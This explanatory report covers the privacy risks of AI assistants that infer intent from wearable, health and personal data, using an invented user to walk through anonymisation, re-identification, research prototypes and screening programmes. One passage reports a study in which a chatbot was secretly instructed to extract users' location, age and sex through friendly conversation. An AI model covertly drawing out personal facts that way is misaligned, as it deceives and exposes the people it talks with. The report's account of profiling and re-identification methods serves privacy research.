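# Inferring intent from biometric and personal-history data: the privacy risks, and whether anonymisation protects users

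## What do intent-inferring systems collect, and what does it mean to anonymise the data?

Intent inference means estimating from data what a person wants, plans or is about to do, without the person saying so. A map app does a simple version of this when it offers the route to the office at half past seven on a Monday. AI assistants can now use much more data, including biometric and personal-history data. Biometric data are measurements of the body or behaviour, such as heart rate, gait, face or voice, though some laws define the term more narrowly. Personal-history data are records of a person's life held on devices and in files, such as messages, photos, locations, app use and health records. European Union law defines emotion recognition to include inferring intentions from biometric data.

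Companies that hold such data often reassure users that they anonymise it. People use that word for several different procedures, which are easiest to tell apart by following one person's data from the sensor to the file that a company might call anonymous.

### One user's data

Helen Marsh is an invented user. She is 41, lives in Duluth, Minnesota, runs a few times a week, and has connected her watch, phone, photo library, chats and medical records to one AI assistant.

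The watch produces by far the most data. Its motion sensor takes dozens of readings a second, which software turns into steps, workouts and hours of sleep. It also measures her heart rate every few minutes, and almost continuously while she runs. Her phone logs her location every few minutes when she is moving, and records each app she opens. Her photo library grows by two or three pictures on a working day and by a hundred on holiday. Each file usually includes the time and place the picture was taken, as well as any faces and street signs in it. She types to the assistant several times a day, in her own words, sometimes about things she has told nobody else. Her medical file changes perhaps four times a year, but a single new line can include the name of an illness or a drug.

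An assistant infers intent by combining data from several sources, some more revealing than others. A single prescription reveals a great deal, but a single heart-rate reading, one of hundreds recorded each day, reveals almost nothing. For example, in late May a user named Helen has a confirmation email for an entry in a 10-kilometre race on 13 June. Her watch has recorded no run for nine days, and she has asked in a chat about a sore knee. The assistant offers her a gentler training plan and a physiotherapist's number, though she requested neither, because it estimated that she still means to race but has doubts. That estimate could be wrong, since the entry may be for her sister.

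### What ChatGPT and Gemini connect to

Helen could set up most of this today. OpenAI tested a health section of ChatGPT with a limited group early in 2026 and began opening it to adult users across the United States on 23 July, according to its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android* (Schwartz, 2026) reported the Android version on 24 November. Users can connect Apple Health or its Android counterpart, Health Connect, along with records from US hospital systems, the clinic chain One Medical and the lab-testing company Function Health. Watches and apps from firms such as Oura, Garmin and Strava send data through the phone's own health app, according to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*. The data listed in OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) include lab results, prescriptions and vital signs such as heart rate. Apple Health may also contain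 data on medications, menstrual cycles and sexual activity, as iDrop News' *OpenAI Beats Apple to the Punch with ‘ChatGPT Health’* pointed out. Apple lets users grant access category by category, so Helen could withhold those and still share her heart rate.

The health feature mostly answers questions, which takes little guessing about intent. The software has to guess more when it contacts the user unprompted. ChatGPT can send what OpenAI calls proactive updates, for example when a new trend appears in a user's health data. OpenAI is also extending the health feature to "dots", agents that keep working between conversations. OpenAI promises in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published on 2 December 2026, that dots will "find ways to help before you ask". For example, a dot might notice that a television the user bought a few weeks ago has dropped in price, then prepare a refund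 request for the user to approve.

ChatGPT can also connect to personal data well beyond health. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for August to October 2026 list a plugin that can read and search a Mac user's text messages, connections to iCloud mail and calendars, and the extension of bank-account connections to users on the free plan.

OpenAI makes three privacy promises about the health data and has changed two of them since the launch. In July, ChatGPT asked permission by default before each use of connected health data. On 14 September, OpenAI changed the default for new connections so that ChatGPT may use the data without asking whenever it is relevant, unless the user attempts a sensitive action such as emailing a training plan to a running partner. OpenAI's stated reason was that more than 70% of the feature's users had already switched the prompts off.

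OpenAI has also narrowed its promise about training. At launch it said it would not train its foundation models on the connected data or on any conversation that used it, whatever the user's settings. Under the notice of 19 November, the promise covers only the synced data itself. OpenAI may use conversations that refer to that data, and content derived from it, to improve its models unless the user's settings forbid it. If Helen asks why her resting pulse has risen from 58 to 66 since April, the file from her watch stays out of training, but the conversation in which she and ChatGPT repeat those numbers and discuss the cause may be included. OpenAI still rules out using the synced data to target advertisements.

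OpenAI has kept its original terms on deletion. When a user disconnects a source, the company deletes the synced data from its systems within 30 days. Data that has already entered a conversation stays until the user deletes that conversation. If ChatGPT's memory function is on, it can also save notes from conversations about health and use them in later chats, though OpenAI does not create these notes directly from the synced files.

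Google's equivalent starts from data that the company already holds. Personal Intelligence, which it launched in the United States as a test version for paying subscribers on 14 January 2026, links the Gemini assistant to Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search. Google's product page, *Personal Intelligence*, also lists preferences from past chats. Gemini could already fetch items from these services. Fortune (2026) reported that it can now reason across them and offer insights unprompted. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026), a Google vice-president, describes asking for the tyre size of the family minivan at a tyre shop. Gemini also suggested all-weather tyres, citing road trips to Oklahoma that it had found in the photo library, and later read the van's number plate from a picture.

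Woodward acknowledges that such inference can go wrong. Gemini may treat a man as a golfer because there are hundreds of photos of him at a golf course, when he goes only because his son plays. It may also miss a user's divorce.

The connections are off until the user turns them on, and Google tries to keep Gemini from volunteering assumptions about sensitive matters such as health, although it will discuss them if the user asks. According to Woodward, Google does not train its models directly on the inbox or the photo library, but it does train them on prompts and responses after taking steps to "filter or obfuscate" personal data. The number plate should therefore be removed before training, while the exchange about it remains. Woodward does not say how often the filter misses something. Google automatically deletes a user's activity after 18 months by default, according to its *Gemini*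 safety page. If users turn off activity saving, Google still keeps chats for 72 hours, according to Terms.Law, a site that summarises companies' terms.

### From a named record to an anonymous one

Suppose Helen's provider wants to give outside researchers a copy of her record. The table shows a few lines of it, first as the provider stores them and then in two edited versions.

| Field | Original | After pseudonymisation | After de-identification |
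|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Helen Marsh | K-7291 | K-7291 |
| Phone number | 218-555-0142 | removed | removed |
| Birth date | 14 March 1985 | 14 March 1985 | 1985 |
| Sex | female | female | female |
| ZIP code (US postcode) | 55804 | 55804 | 558 |
| Prescription | levothyroxine | levothyroxine | levothyroxine |
| Heart rate, with times | 13 June, 09:00 to 09:54, average 164 | unchanged | unchanged |
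| Chat | "Knee sore again. Is the race on Saturday a bad idea?" | unchanged | removed |

Helen's name and phone number are direct identifiers because each identifies her by itself. Her birth date, sex and ZIP code are quasi-identifiers. Thousands of people share her ZIP code and many share her birth date, but she is probably the only woman in 55804 with that birth date.

Pseudonymisation replaces direct identifiers with a code. All of Helen's records carry the same code, K-7291, so a researcher can follow her sleep from one night to the next. This continuity is usually the reason for choosing the method. Anyone who holds the list pairing codes with names can reverse the process immediately. Others can still try to identify Helen from her birth date, sex and full ZIP code, which remain in the data.

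De-identification means removing or coarsening identifiers by a set procedure. The procedure in the table reduces the birth date to a year and the ZIP code to three digits, and deletes free text because chat messages can contain identifying details. Another procedure might keep the chat and remove only the names. Someone may still be able to identify Helen in a file that has been de-identified by either procedure.

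Data is anonymous when nobody can reasonably link it to a person. The last column of the table may not meet that test, because its heart-rate line still records when K-7291 was running and how hard. A much safer release would drop the individual rows and publish only a summary statistic, for instance that 9% of 3,200 women in their forties in Minnesota had a resting pulse above 75. That statistic includes Helen but contains no individual record of her, so it doesn't help predict whether she will run on Saturday.

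Suppose a running app has also released data without names, and the heart-rate trace of one user, R-118, rises and falls minute by minute with K-7291's on 13 June. Someone who compares the traces can conclude that K-7291 and R-118 are the same person, a step called matching. This links the app's routes to the provider's prescriptions but does not yet reveal who the person is.

The race organisers, however, publish each runner's name and time. If only one woman of about the right age ran from nine o'clock until six minutes to ten, then K-7291 is Helen Marsh. This last step, finding out who a de-identified record belongs to, is called re-identification. Because of the earlier match, it also identifies her in the running app's data.

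Attribute inference means deducing a fact about a person that the data does not state. Helen's record doesn't name an illness, but it lists levothyroxine, which doctors prescribe mainly for an underactive thyroid, so a reader can deduce that she has one. Replacing "Helen Marsh" with "K-7291" does not prevent this. A company that never learns her name can still use the deduction to choose which advertisement or price to show on the device linked to that code. Intent inference is similar because it also adds information to the record that the person never put there.

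In the March 2025 version of its Gemini privacy page, Google stated that it keeps chats seen by human reviewers for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity, because these chats are stored separately and are not connected to the user's account. Terms.Law's later summary gives the same period. Disconnecting a chat from the account removes a direct identifier, but the words of the chat remain. Google says that related data such as language, device type and location, which are quasi-identifiers, can remain too. By the table's definitions, such a chat has been de-identified, but whether it is anonymous depends on what the user wrote in it. The user also cannot delete it, because Google no longer treats it as part of the account.

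In the May 2026 version of the page, Google adds that a user's activity settings do not control the processing of chats "to create anonymized data" for improving its services. Users cannot turn this processing off in those settings, and they have to trust that Google uses "anonymized" in the strict sense.

### Who might see the data

The assistant can't work from an anonymous copy of Helen's data. To advise her, the provider has to link the readings to her account, unless all the computing happens on her phone. Promises of anonymity therefore apply to other copies, such as those used for training, human review or research, and how much they protect her depends on who gets which copy.

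The provider's staff and contractors are the first people who may see a user's data. OpenAI's health notice allows disclosure to outside companies that supply hosting, customer service and safety monitoring, but only for work done on OpenAI's instructions. Google's human reviewers may see chats even when a user has turned off activity saving, to help protect the company, its users and the public. According to Terms.Law, some of these reviewers work for service providers, and Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them.

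Business partners also hold or carry some of the data. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* named b.well, a company that links patients' records from US health-care providers, as the partner for medical files. Linq carries text messages between dots and their owners. Apps that Helen connects may receive whatever she has the assistant send them, although OpenAI says it runs extra checks before an action that would disclose health information.

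De-identified copies usually go to researchers, either at a university or inside the company. Most of them don't want to find Helen, but the copies can still be passed on. When several institutions hold the same file, its safety depends on the least careful one.

Courts and police can demand records that still carry a user's name. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) noted that litigants or government agencies could obtain health information from ChatGPT by subpoena or other court order, while access to reproductive and gender-affirming care in the United States is under threat. Users' data can also end up in disputes that have nothing to do with them, and a lawsuit can interrupt a company's normal deletion schedule. News organisations suing OpenAI over copyright obtained access to millions of ChatGPT logs, including some from temporary chats that the company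 was supposed to delete after 30 days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called for a legal privilege to protect sensitive health and legal information.

Thieves can steal the data by breaking into the provider, a partner or a researcher's laptop, or by logging in with Helen's password. OpenAI encrypts chats in storage and in transit, and adds further encryption for connected health data. Encryption helps if someone steals a disk or intercepts data in transit, but much less if an intruder signs in as Helen.

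A later owner of the provider may acquire all of this data. OpenAI states that it does not sell users' personal data, but the same notice permits disclosure "in connection with a business transaction", which would ordinarily include a merger or a sale of the company. Helen chose her provider, but she will have no say in who buys it, and by then her file may cover ten years of her life.

Two questions remain: how much harm can Helen suffer from what her file contains and what others can infer from it, and how much of that harm does anonymisation prevent?

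## How is intent inferred from such data, and how often is the inference right?

Most systems that infer intent follow the same steps. Sensors record what a person's body or phone is doing, and software turns the readings into a description of the situation. A model combines that description with earlier information about the person, and the system then acts or does nothing. Better sensors improve accuracy, but the type of intent matters more. An everyday wish is much easier to infer than a rare, hidden plan, even with the same equipment.

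### ProAgent, step by step

*ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, December 2025, since revised) describes a research prototype that offers help before the user asks for it. The prototype runs on a phone, a server and augmented-reality glasses, which display text in front of the wearer's eyes. Suppose Helen wears the glasses on a trip into town.

The low-power sensors stay on all the time. A motion sensor detects whether she is moving, GPS gives her position, and a microphone picks up conversations, which the software transcribes. The camera uses much more power, so while she sits at home it takes only one picture a minute. When she starts walking, or comes near a place such as a shop, restaurant or station, it takes one every five seconds.

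The software converts most of these readings into text. For example, it turns her coordinates into a note that she is near a bus stop, and the motion signal into "moving". It also keeps a short history of what it recently sensed and what help it offered.

ProAgent combines this with a profile of Helen. She can write the first entries herself, for example that she watches prices or prefers the bus to a taxi. The system infers others from her reactions. If she complains about a timetable reminder at one stop, it can store a note that she doesn't want reminders there, along with the stop's coordinates. Irrelevant notes make the model slower and less accurate, so a small program identifies the type of scene from the objects in the camera's view and retrieves only the notes for that scene.

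A vision-language model, which can process images as well as text, then writes a short description of what Helen seems to be doing before judging whether she needs anything. If it finds no clear need, the glasses stay silent and the camera can return to its slower rate. Otherwise the model chooses from 20 tools, including a bus timetable, a price lookup and a web search, and writes a message based on the result. Before the message appears, the software compares successive camera frames, because a steady view suggests that Helen is looking at something rather than walking past it. It also blocks messages that nearly repeat a recent one.

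Some glasses already on sale split processing in a similar way. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Xiaomi AI Glasses and the RayNeo V4 pair a low-power chip with a faster one. In designs of this kind, the low-power chip monitors motion and listens for wake words while the main processor sleeps. The largest models need more computing power than glasses can hold, so the harder reasoning usually happens in the cloud.

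Yang and colleagues point out that ProAgent can run on a personal laptop, which would keep the recordings local. But their prototype sent the wearer's coordinates to Google's mapping services to identify nearby places, and a price lookup reveals to an online shop which product she is looking at.

### How often ProAgent is right

Yang and colleagues tested the system on two datasets. The first, CAB-Lite, is a public collection of sensor recordings with labels for when help is appropriate. The second came from 20 volunteers, 12 men and 8 women with an average age of 24, who wore a camera and carried a phone. The volunteers marked the moments when they would have wanted help.

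ProAgent's competitors included ContextLLM, in which a language model reasons over sensor readings, an earlier proactive assistant called ContextAgent, and a vision-language model instructed to reason step by step. ProAgent was up to 27.7% more accurate than these systems at deciding whether the user wanted help, and its rate of false detections was up to 20.5% lower. The first version of the paper gave its absolute accuracy as 83.3% on real-world data. When the team removed all commuting and shopping examples from the training data and tested the model on those situations, accuracy was still 81.6%, which suggests that the model can handle some situations it was not trained on.

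An accuracy of 83.3% means that about one decision in six is wrong. Helen cannot work out from the relative gain in false detections how often the glasses would interrupt her for nothing. If the glasses made one decision a minute, however, roughly ten an hour would be wrong. Some would be needless offers of help, unless the later checks caught them, and in other cases the glasses would stay silent when she wanted help.

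Errors are also hard to define, because people do not always know in advance what help they want. A volunteer might not mark a moment as one for a reminder to stand up, but find the reminder reasonable on seeing it, and the test would still count it as a false detection. Other errors were clearer, such as those caused by motion blur or those where the model offered a service that the volunteer never used.

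The same 20 volunteers rated the suggestions in a questionnaire. Seventeen were satisfied and willing to use ProAgent in daily life. Fifteen found the content useful, while two did not. Fifteen did not find it intrusive, and the other five were neutral. They liked concrete facts such as arrival times. They also liked price comparisons for expensive goods, though some found these promotional. They complained that competing systems reacted to advertisements in the subway while the volunteers were looking at their phones.

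These ratings are encouraging, but they come from a small, young group, 18 of whom had never used a proactive assistant. The participants also judged suggestions for situations the prototype had recorded, rather than living with the interruptions for months.

### Why a fast pulse fits many intentions

ProAgent does not measure heart rate. If Helen's watch supplied it, the system could infer from a faster heartbeat that her body was working harder or that she was aroused, but not why, much less what she planned to do about it. Her heart speeds up when she climbs stairs, drinks coffee, has a fever, stands in a hot room, is frightened or looks forward to something.

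Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, shows how much a signal should change an estimate. It works most simply with odds:

odds after the signal = odds before × (how often the signal occurs with the intent ÷ how often it occurs without it)

Suppose Helen is at a bus stop with a pulse of 118, and the assistant is estimating whether she is late and would like a faster route. Before using her pulse, it puts the chance at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that 60% of people who are late have a fast pulse, as do 30% of people who are not, because many of them have just walked uphill. A fast pulse is then twice as likely among people who are late, so the odds double to 2 to 9. This is a chance of about 18%, which still leaves her intent uncertain.

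Now suppose it uses her calendar instead of her pulse, and the calendar lists an appointment across town in 20 minutes. If such an entry is 20 times as common among people who are late as among those who are not, the odds that she is late become 20 to 9, a probability of 69%. Using both signals raises this to about 82%, if they are independent.

Her history matters too, because it supplies a baseline. If her pulse reaches 118 every time she walks up the hill to this stop, the reading is equally likely whether or not she is late. The ratio is then 1, so the estimate should not change.

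Context also made ProAgent more accurate. In the first version of the paper, removing the camera images reduced accuracy by 26.6%, and removing the profile reduced it by 20.2%. More context was not always better, though. Retrieving only the notes that suited the scene gave up to 13.9% higher accuracy than loading every note or loading the same number at random. This creates a privacy trade-off, because the data most useful for guessing what Helen wants also describes her life in the most detail.

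### Sensors compared with asking the person

Suicide researchers have studied whether body and phone signals add anything to asking the person. Büscher, Winkler and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review on passive sensing for the prediction of suicidal thoughts*, found 11 studies that used data from phones or wearables to predict suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Passive sensing means the device collects data without the person having to do anything. Four of the studies tested whether such data improved on what people reported themselves, and three found that it added nothing.

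Many of these studies measure accuracy by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen case with the outcome than to a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Czyz and colleagues, one of the teams in the review, gave Fitbits to 102 young adults who had come to an emergency department at acute risk of suicide. For eight weeks, they also asked the participants about their state four times a day. Horwitz and colleagues followed two groups of first-year doctors through the first three months of their training. The table shows the AUC for each kind of data.

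| Study | Questions alone | Sensors alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czyz and colleagues, 102 patients | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Horwitz and colleagues, 2,881 doctors | 0.735 | not given | 0.739 |
| Horwitz and colleagues, 2,459 doctors | 0.74 | not given | 0.70 |

For the patients, predictions from the wristband alone were little better than guessing. For the second group of doctors, adding sleep, activity and heart-rate data to daily mood ratings made the predictions less accurate. Extra data can have this effect because a model may learn patterns that occurred only by chance in the group it was trained on.

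The study that did find a benefit followed 25 hospital patients who wore a wristband measuring electrodermal activity, which is small changes in the skin's electrical properties that come with sweating. In seven of eight models, adding this signal improved estimates of how severe a patient's suicidal thoughts were. But it worsened estimates of whether the patient had such thoughts at all, again in seven of eight. One explanation is that sweating, like a fast pulse, reflects how agitated people are but not what they are agitated about.

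Phone data did better in a study by Barrigon and colleagues, who followed 225 outpatients for six months. They used changes in distance travelled, steps, time at home and app use to predict suicide attempts and psychiatric emergency visits within a week, with an AUC of 0.78. All the patients had a history of suicidal thoughts or attempts, so the researchers already knew whom to watch and looked for changes from each person's routine.

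The evidence has serious weaknesses. Büscher and colleagues rated most of the studies' analyses as having a high risk of bias, and found that only three studies had split their data or otherwise cross-checked the model. A model tested only on its training data may be wrong about new patients.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptualization From the Sensors to Suicide-Related Outcomes*, reviewed 14 studies, six of which the earlier review had also covered. They regard body signals such as heart-rate variability (the variation in the time between heartbeats) as the most promising. All four studies of such signals found some link with suicide risk, but they had only 188 participants in total, and the reviewers counted a study as positive if any one of its measures reached statistical significance.

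AUCs in the review ranged from 0.56 to 0.89. The best model used data from 59 people, 20 of them healthy, and relied partly on clinicians' ratings of how depressed the patients were. Sleep and activity data contributed little. The model predicted an item on a clinician's depression scale, so some of its success may come from one clinical judgement predicting another.

A real statistical link can still be a poor basis for prediction. Auerbach and colleagues, also in this review, tracked the locations of 186 adolescents for six months. When a participant spent more time at home than usual, the odds of a suicidal crisis in the following week roughly doubled. Yet the AUC was only 0.64, since teenagers also stay at home because of flu or exams. Kim and colleagues likewise note that seeing fewer people may signal a crisis for one person but be routine for another.

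In *Smartphone-based text obtained via passive sensing*, Ammerman, Kleiman and colleagues (2025) recorded the phone screens of 79 people who had recently had suicidal thoughts or behaviour. An app took a screenshot every five seconds while the phone was in use, collecting about 7.5 million images in 28 days. The researchers used software to extract the text, counted words from a 276-word list, and compared the counts with participants' answers to six short surveys a day.

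Words about suicidal thoughts and general distress tended to accompany higher risk, but the correlations were small, and the study did not test how accurately the text could predict anyone's state. But when more words from the list of suicide methods appeared than was usual for a person, that person was more likely to report no active suicidal thoughts. The researchers suggest that words such as "bridge" often had nothing to do with suicide. Words from that list appeared in almost 46% of all ten-minute periods, so an alarm based on them would have gone off very often.

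The word list came from a crisis line, where it had worked much better. It caught 98% of crisis conversations, and 66% of the conversations it flagged were real crises. Knowing that someone has contacted a crisis line can help show what their words mean, whereas words on a phone screen may come from news, maps or other people's jokes.

The strongest reason to continue this research is that surveys also have limits. People tire of them, and Ammerman and colleagues cite early evidence that people answer less often during a suicidal crisis. A sensor that adds nothing to survey answers on an ordinary day could therefore still be useful when someone stops replying. This would need to be tested separately, and it applies mainly to patients who have agreed to be monitored.

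### Screening travellers for hostile intent

Someone planning an attack will not answer a survey honestly, so security agencies have looked for signs that people cannot easily hide. One early attempt was Project Hostile Intent, a US research programme that used a camera and software to look for signs of deception while an officer questioned a traveller. According to the Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Experimental Testing of Project Hostile Intent Technology* (2008), the finished system would silently alert the officer, who could then ask more questions. The State University of New York at Buffalo had tested the technology in its laboratory in 2006 and 2007, and the next step was to record passengers at an airport.

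The department kept the list of behavioural signs secret. The assessment gave no accuracy figure, only a template for reporting one later, which said the system "is accurate in detecting deception X% of the time". The department conceded that a passenger who was late for a flight or too hot could show similar signs. One purpose of the airport test was to find out how much this mattered.

The assessment also contained an early version of the anonymity argument. The department planned to film everyone who passed through one secondary-screening point, without recording sound or names. It reasoned that there was a privacy risk only because the officer on the spot knew who each passenger was, and that the researchers would neither receive names nor look for them. Passengers could not opt out. The planned sign mentioned only video surveillance, because the department feared that telling people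 about the experiment would change their behaviour.

This argument is incomplete because the video shows the passenger's face, and anyone who can compare it with named photographs may be able to identify the passenger. The department classed the recordings as personally identifiable information. It promised to store them securely, give only the research team access, and destroy the video after the project. Those measures limit who can see the recordings but don't make them anonymous.

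Leaving out the names also disadvantaged passengers. The department gave them no way to see or correct their data, partly on the grounds that the videos were not linked to a name.

A second programme, Future Attribute Screening Technology (FAST), added measurements of the body. It used remote sensors that could measure heart rate and facial temperature, according to Physics Today's *How effective is the screening of airline passengers?* (2010). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, later obtained government documents through a freedom-of-information request. They showed that FAST also measured breathing and was meant to detect "malintent", the intent to cause harm. The department had already carried out field tests and was considering using the system at conventions and sporting events. Neither EPIC nor Physics Today gives a figure for FAST's accuracy.

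The European Union later funded a related project, iBorderCtrl, which ran from 2016 to 2019. Travellers answered an animated border guard's questions over a webcam while software analysed their faces for signs of deception.

The best public evidence on such signs comes from a programme that used people instead of sensors. From the 2007 fiscal year, the US Transportation Security Administration stationed officers at airports to watch passengers for suspicious behaviour, and it spent about $900 million on this over the following years. In *Aviation Security* (2013), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the available evidence did not support the method. It cited four reviews of more than 400 studies from the previous 60 years, which found that people detect deception from behaviour no better than chance, or only slightly better.

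Of the 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that some of the signs were subjective. The rates at which officers sent passengers for extra screening also varied widely between airports, which suggests that they were not all detecting the same thing.

The Department of Homeland Security disagreed. Its 2011 study found that the officers identified high-risk passengers, such as those with forged documents, more often than random selection did. GAO judged the result inconclusive. The officers knew which passengers had been picked at random, which could have influenced how they treated those passengers. The TSA had also added 18 airports to the study more than seven months after adding the previous airport, so seasonal differences could have distorted the comparison.

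The TSA ended the separate programme in 2017 and shortened its list of signs from 94 to 36. To defend the shorter list, it sent GAO 178 sources. GAO found no valid evidence for the signs in 175 of them, and the other three could support only eight of the 36 signs.

These findings concern human observers, so they do not prove that a sensor would fail. A sensor can measure a flushed face more precisely than an officer. But the extra precision helps only if people with hostile plans flush more than people who are late for a flight. This is hard to test because real attackers are so rare that researchers have to substitute laboratory volunteers or passengers with forged papers. Someone with a forged passport may be nervous about the passport and have no wish to harm anyone.

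### Ten people in a million

Even if the signs were fairly reliable, most alarms would still be false, because so few passengers intend harm. Suppose that 10 of 1,000,000 passengers intend harm, and that a detector correctly classifies 80% of those who do and 80% of those who don't. It would flag 8 of the 10, but also 20% of the other 999,990, which is 199,998 people. A flagged passenger would have about a 1 in 25,000 chance of intending harm.

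Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The detector flags 80% of hostile passengers and 20% of the rest, so an alarm multiplies the odds that a passenger is hostile by four, from 10:999,990 to 40:999,990. Those odds are still tiny, so the 80% figure is nearly useless as a guide to what an alarm means. A machine that never raised an alarm would catch no hostile passengers but would still be right about 99.999% of all passengers.

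For half of its alarms to be correct while it still catches 8 of the 10, the detector could wrongly flag only 8 of the million passengers. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 0.0008%.

Under the plan for Project Hostile Intent, an alarm would only lead to more questions, so that an officer could identify passengers who were merely hot or late. This reduces the harm of each false alarm, but the questions take time. At five minutes each, 200,006 alarms would take nearly 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work for one officer. The Department of Homeland Security also hoped to reduce screening for passengers who did not trigger the system. The two hostile passengers the detector missed would then face less scrutiny than before.

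A second test would help if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. With such a detector of the same quality, about 40,000 innocent passengers would fail both tests, along with 6 or 7 of the 10 hostile ones. In practice the mistakes would often coincide, because someone who has just run to the gate has a fast pulse, a warm face and heavy breathing.

The same detector would work well at Helen's bus stop. Suppose that 60 of 100 people waiting there want to know when the next bus comes. If the detector again classifies 80% of each group correctly, it shows the timetable to 48 people who want it and 8 who don't, so 86% of its offers are correct. Showing the timetable to everyone at the stop would be right 60% of the time.

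If the glasses infer Helen's intent wrongly at the bus stop, she sees a message she didn't want. She can tell them to stop, and in tests by Yang and colleagues, learning from this kind of feedback reduced false detections by a further 5.8%.

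## What else does the data reveal, and what harm can follow?

A wrong guess at the bus stop briefly distracts Helen. But the step, pulse and chat records behind that guess also contain evidence about her temperament and health. Anyone who holds the records can look for that evidence years later without collecting any more data.

### Personality from a fitness tracker

In *Watch your Watch* (2023), Zufferey, Humbert and colleagues tested whether data from an ordinary fitness wristband reveals the wearer's personality. They gave Fitbits to 230 students in Lausanne, Switzerland, and analysed the data of the 204 who wore them at least half the time over four months in 2020. The band recorded steps and average heart rate for every minute, along with sleep, exercise and battery level. Each student completed a 240-item questionnaire that scores five personality traits.

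For each trait, the researchers divided the students into low, middle and high thirds, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time. A machine-learning model then predicted each student's third after training only on the other 203. It was right for 52% of students on extraversion, 50% on neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood) and 45% on openness to new experience. It did not reliably beat chance on conscientiousness or agreeableness.

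Some earlier studies reported better results from phone records, but in those studies the test data influenced the choice of model, which inflates accuracy. The patterns in the Fitbit data are at least plausible. For example, extraverted students took more steps late at night, particularly between Thursday and Friday.

For neuroticism, a model given only the student's gender scored 48%, so the sensor data added very little to a detail most users enter in their profiles. The sensor data without gender still scored 47%, so withholding gender would not have protected students much.

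An employer could learn little about Helen from a model that is only 52% accurate. The model is more useful to someone dealing with large numbers of people. If an advertiser sorted a million similar users into thirds by extraversion, guessing would place about 333,000 correctly and the Fitbit model about 520,000, and each wrongly chosen advertisement would cost very little.

These inferences depended on the time of day. When the researchers withheld gender and used daily average heart rates and daily step totals, none of the five results was significantly better than chance. Helen could therefore reveal much less about her personality by sharing only a daily step count with a fitness app. Few users would think of this, since 47% of the students expected such inferences to be slightly precise at best.

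### Illness from the pulse

Most smartwatches measure the pulse by shining a light into the skin and recording how much comes back, which changes as each heartbeat pushes blood through the vessels. The watch usually shows the wearer only the number of beats per minute, but the full recording contains far more medical information, because the shape of each pulse wave also depends on how the heart pumps and how stiff the arteries are.

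In *AnyPPG*, Nie, Fang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on more than 100,000 hours of pulse recordings from nearly 59,000 people. Each recording came with a simultaneous electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity. The model learned to match the two, which favours features from the heart over noise from movement. The researchers then trained it on patients' diagnoses and tested it on 1,468 conditions in 15,759 other patients.

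The model reached an AUC of at least 0.70 for 307 of the conditions, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It scored 0.84 for congestive heart failure, which is unsurprising, but also 0.81 for dementia, 0.77 for Parkinson's disease and 0.75 for chronic kidney failure. Of the 307 conditions, 230 were not diseases of the circulation.

Age may explain part of this. Arteries stiffen as people get older, and dementia is mostly a disease of old age, so a model that only estimated age from the pulse would predict dementia fairly well. Nie and colleagues therefore compared their model with one that was given each patient's age, sex and race. The pulse model did better on 57.4% of the conditions, but not on the other 600-plus. All the patients came from a single clinical cohort, so nobody yet knows how well the results would hold for healthy people wearing watches.

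Samsung researchers have tried to infer blood test results from watch recordings. For *HiMAE*, Lee, Tanade and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 80,000 hours of pulse data from 47,644 people, split into ten-second pieces. They tested whether it could separate high from low results in seven blood measurements, including potassium and A1C, which reflects average blood sugar over two or three months. They report preliminary evidence that it could do so better than chance.

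This was easier than a real diagnosis because the researchers compared people in the top quarter of results with those in the bottom quarter and left out everyone in between. They call the findings exploratory and not clinically actionable. Even for blood pressure, which is much more directly connected to the pulse, the models' estimates were off by around 10 millimetres of mercury, too much for clinical use.

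The Samsung model is small enough to run on a watch, so Helen's pulse recording never has to leave her wrist. That protects the recording, but an app could still analyse it there and send its maker the result. A single line reading "blood sugar probably high" would be more sensitive than the hours of recording it came from.

### Personal facts from ordinary text

Writing reveals much more than sensor data, because people unintentionally include clues to where they live and what they do. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make hook turns.

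The researchers collected 5,814 comments by 520 users of the discussion site Reddit. They read the comments and recorded what they could infer about eight personal attributes, then gave the comments to nine language models. GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' answer 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses did 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex, at 97.8%, and worst on income, at 62.5%. Unlike the models, the researchers could see which forum each comment came from and use a search engine. But nobody asked the Reddit users themselves, so the figures measure agreement with the researchers' answers, which may be wrong.

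Staab and colleagues also ran the comments through commercial anonymisation software that masks names, places, dates and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%. Masking worked best on facts that people stated outright. It reduced accuracy across the attributes tested by less than eight percentage points on the comments that human readers found hardest, because the clues were turns of phrase and context that the software did not recognise.

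A chatbot can also draw out such clues by asking questions. In another test, the researchers gave one a hidden instruction to find out where users lived, their age and their sex, while appearing to make friendly conversation. A second copy of GPT-4 simulated the users, with instructions not to reveal those facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot guessed correctly 59.2% of the time.

Later software extracts more personal information from the same text. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) describe AutoProfiler, which divides the work among four copies of a language model. One plans, one fetches posts, one extracts facts, and one checks for contradictions. They compared AutoProfiler with Staab and colleagues' method and a conventional tool for extracting personal details, using comments by 300 invented people whose details were known.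 The table shows the percentage of correct answers. AutoProfiler and Staab and colleagues' method both used GPT-5.

| Attribute | Conventional tool | Staab and colleagues' method | AutoProfiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 21.2 | 71.9 | 84.8 |
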